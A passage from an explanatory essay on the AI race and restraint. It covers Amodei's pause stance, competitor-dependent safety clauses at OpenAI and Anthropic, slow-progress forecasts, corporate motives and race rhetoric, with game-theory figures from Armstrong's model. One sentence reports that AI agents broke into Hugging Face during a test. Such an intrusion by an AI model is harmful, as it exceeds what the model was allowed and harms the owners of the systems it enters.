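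Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, so his answer would show whether competition is his real objection.

Others want to ban superintelligent AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw it permanently. An open letter against developing superintelligence had already gathered more than 50,000 signatures in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

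### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Two leading companies have written the racing argument into their own rules. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. The company may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase them. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

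Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule depends on | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic's lead over its competitors |
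| What the company may do | Adjust its safeguards | Continue development instead of pausing |

OpenAI's clause responds to an action that outsiders can usually observe, while Anthropic's rule depends on the size of a lead, which is hard to measure when rivals keep their best models secret. Anthropic's rule resembles the equation for public capabilities in Armstrong's model, where the size of the lead limits how much safety the leader can choose. If two equally advanced companies followed such a rule, neither would have to pause, however dangerous both thought their systems were.

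There is a reasonable case for these clauses. A company that stops alone may achieve little, as developers B and C showed, and it gives up its influence over how others behave. A promise that its managers expect to break is also worth little. But with such a clause, rivals know in advance that their carelessness will loosen the company's restraint. A promise to pause if competitors do the same would give rivals a better incentive.

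A company can choose to do more than the rules require. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

### Forecasts of slow progress

Some people oppose restraint because they expect AI to change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses and institutions will take decades to absorb even very capable systems. They think society would then have time to adapt, and that governments should focus on making society more resilient instead of restricting development.

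Evidence for this view can go out of date quickly. In late 2025, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real computer-based jobs, but the Center for AI Safety newsletter that reported this result also noted steady improvement. Slow adoption also gives little protection against the dangers that worry Amodei most. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so no business had to adopt them first.

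A forecast of slow progress also weakens the case for racing, because a country has less reason to hurry if it expects no decisive advantage soon. Someone who dismisses restraint because they expect slow progress can't consistently warn that China is about to win.

A limit that applies only above a certain capability would impose little burden if progress were slow, because few systems would reach it. Governments would still have to build up inspections and legal powers that they could misuse. But forecasters who are unsure about the pace of progress can support such a limit more easily than one that starts immediately.

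### Who would profit from a slowdown?

Critics suspect leading companies of wanting rules that protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition leads to bad outcomes and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

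Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, defended Amodei against a similar charge over an earlier essay and saw him as someone who felt obliged to describe what he thought was coming. Readers can't check his motives, and a self-interested person can still be right about a risk, so it is more useful to ask what each company would lose if its proposal were adopted.

Limits at the frontier restrict the leaders first and give followers time to catch up, so they would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than a small developer. Expensive paperwork for everyone would instead favour large companies. An agreement that slowed all of the leading developers equally could also help them, since each would keep its place while spending less on the race. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also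 admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

His later proposals fit the suspicion less well. He published the second essay after the share sale, so it can't have been marketing for the sale, and he opposes letting federal rules replace stricter state laws or shield companies from lawsuits. He also accepts Karpf's main point that self-regulation is not enough, which makes the choice of regulator more important than his motives.

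Companies can profit from racing as well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms used the contest with China to argue for reduced regulation, military partnerships and export controls. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, opposed AI safety rules, arguing that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk. Readers who distrust Amodei's forecast of danger because of his financial interest have the same reason to distrust forecasts of a Chinese victory from companies that want fewer rules.

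### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race carries risks beyond those of a real race. It can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and it can make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to help find descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead. If describing AI development as a race leads developers to race, it would be another forecast that helps bring about what it predicts, as in the research on performative prediction.

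The personal essay *The AI Race* claims that the race metaphor has already become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It dates this to Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and cites Anthropic's weaker pause commitment as evidence that race thinking overrides stated principles. Neither example shows that race rhetoric was the cause. Companies were already competing for customers and researchers, and Microsoft's fear of Google in 2019 did not depend on Putin's remark. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves noted that the language partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of national goals for AI.

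The payoff table helps identify when the language would matter. In the original version, each developer does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so changing the language alone would achieve nothing. In the version with more dangerous racing, developer A slows down if it expects developer B to do so and races if it expects B to race. A speech that convinces each side that the other will never stop is then enough to start a race that neither wanted. Such talk can also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, by persuading people that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. In their model, with two teams that know each other's capabilities and µ = 2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%, even though the technology is the same.
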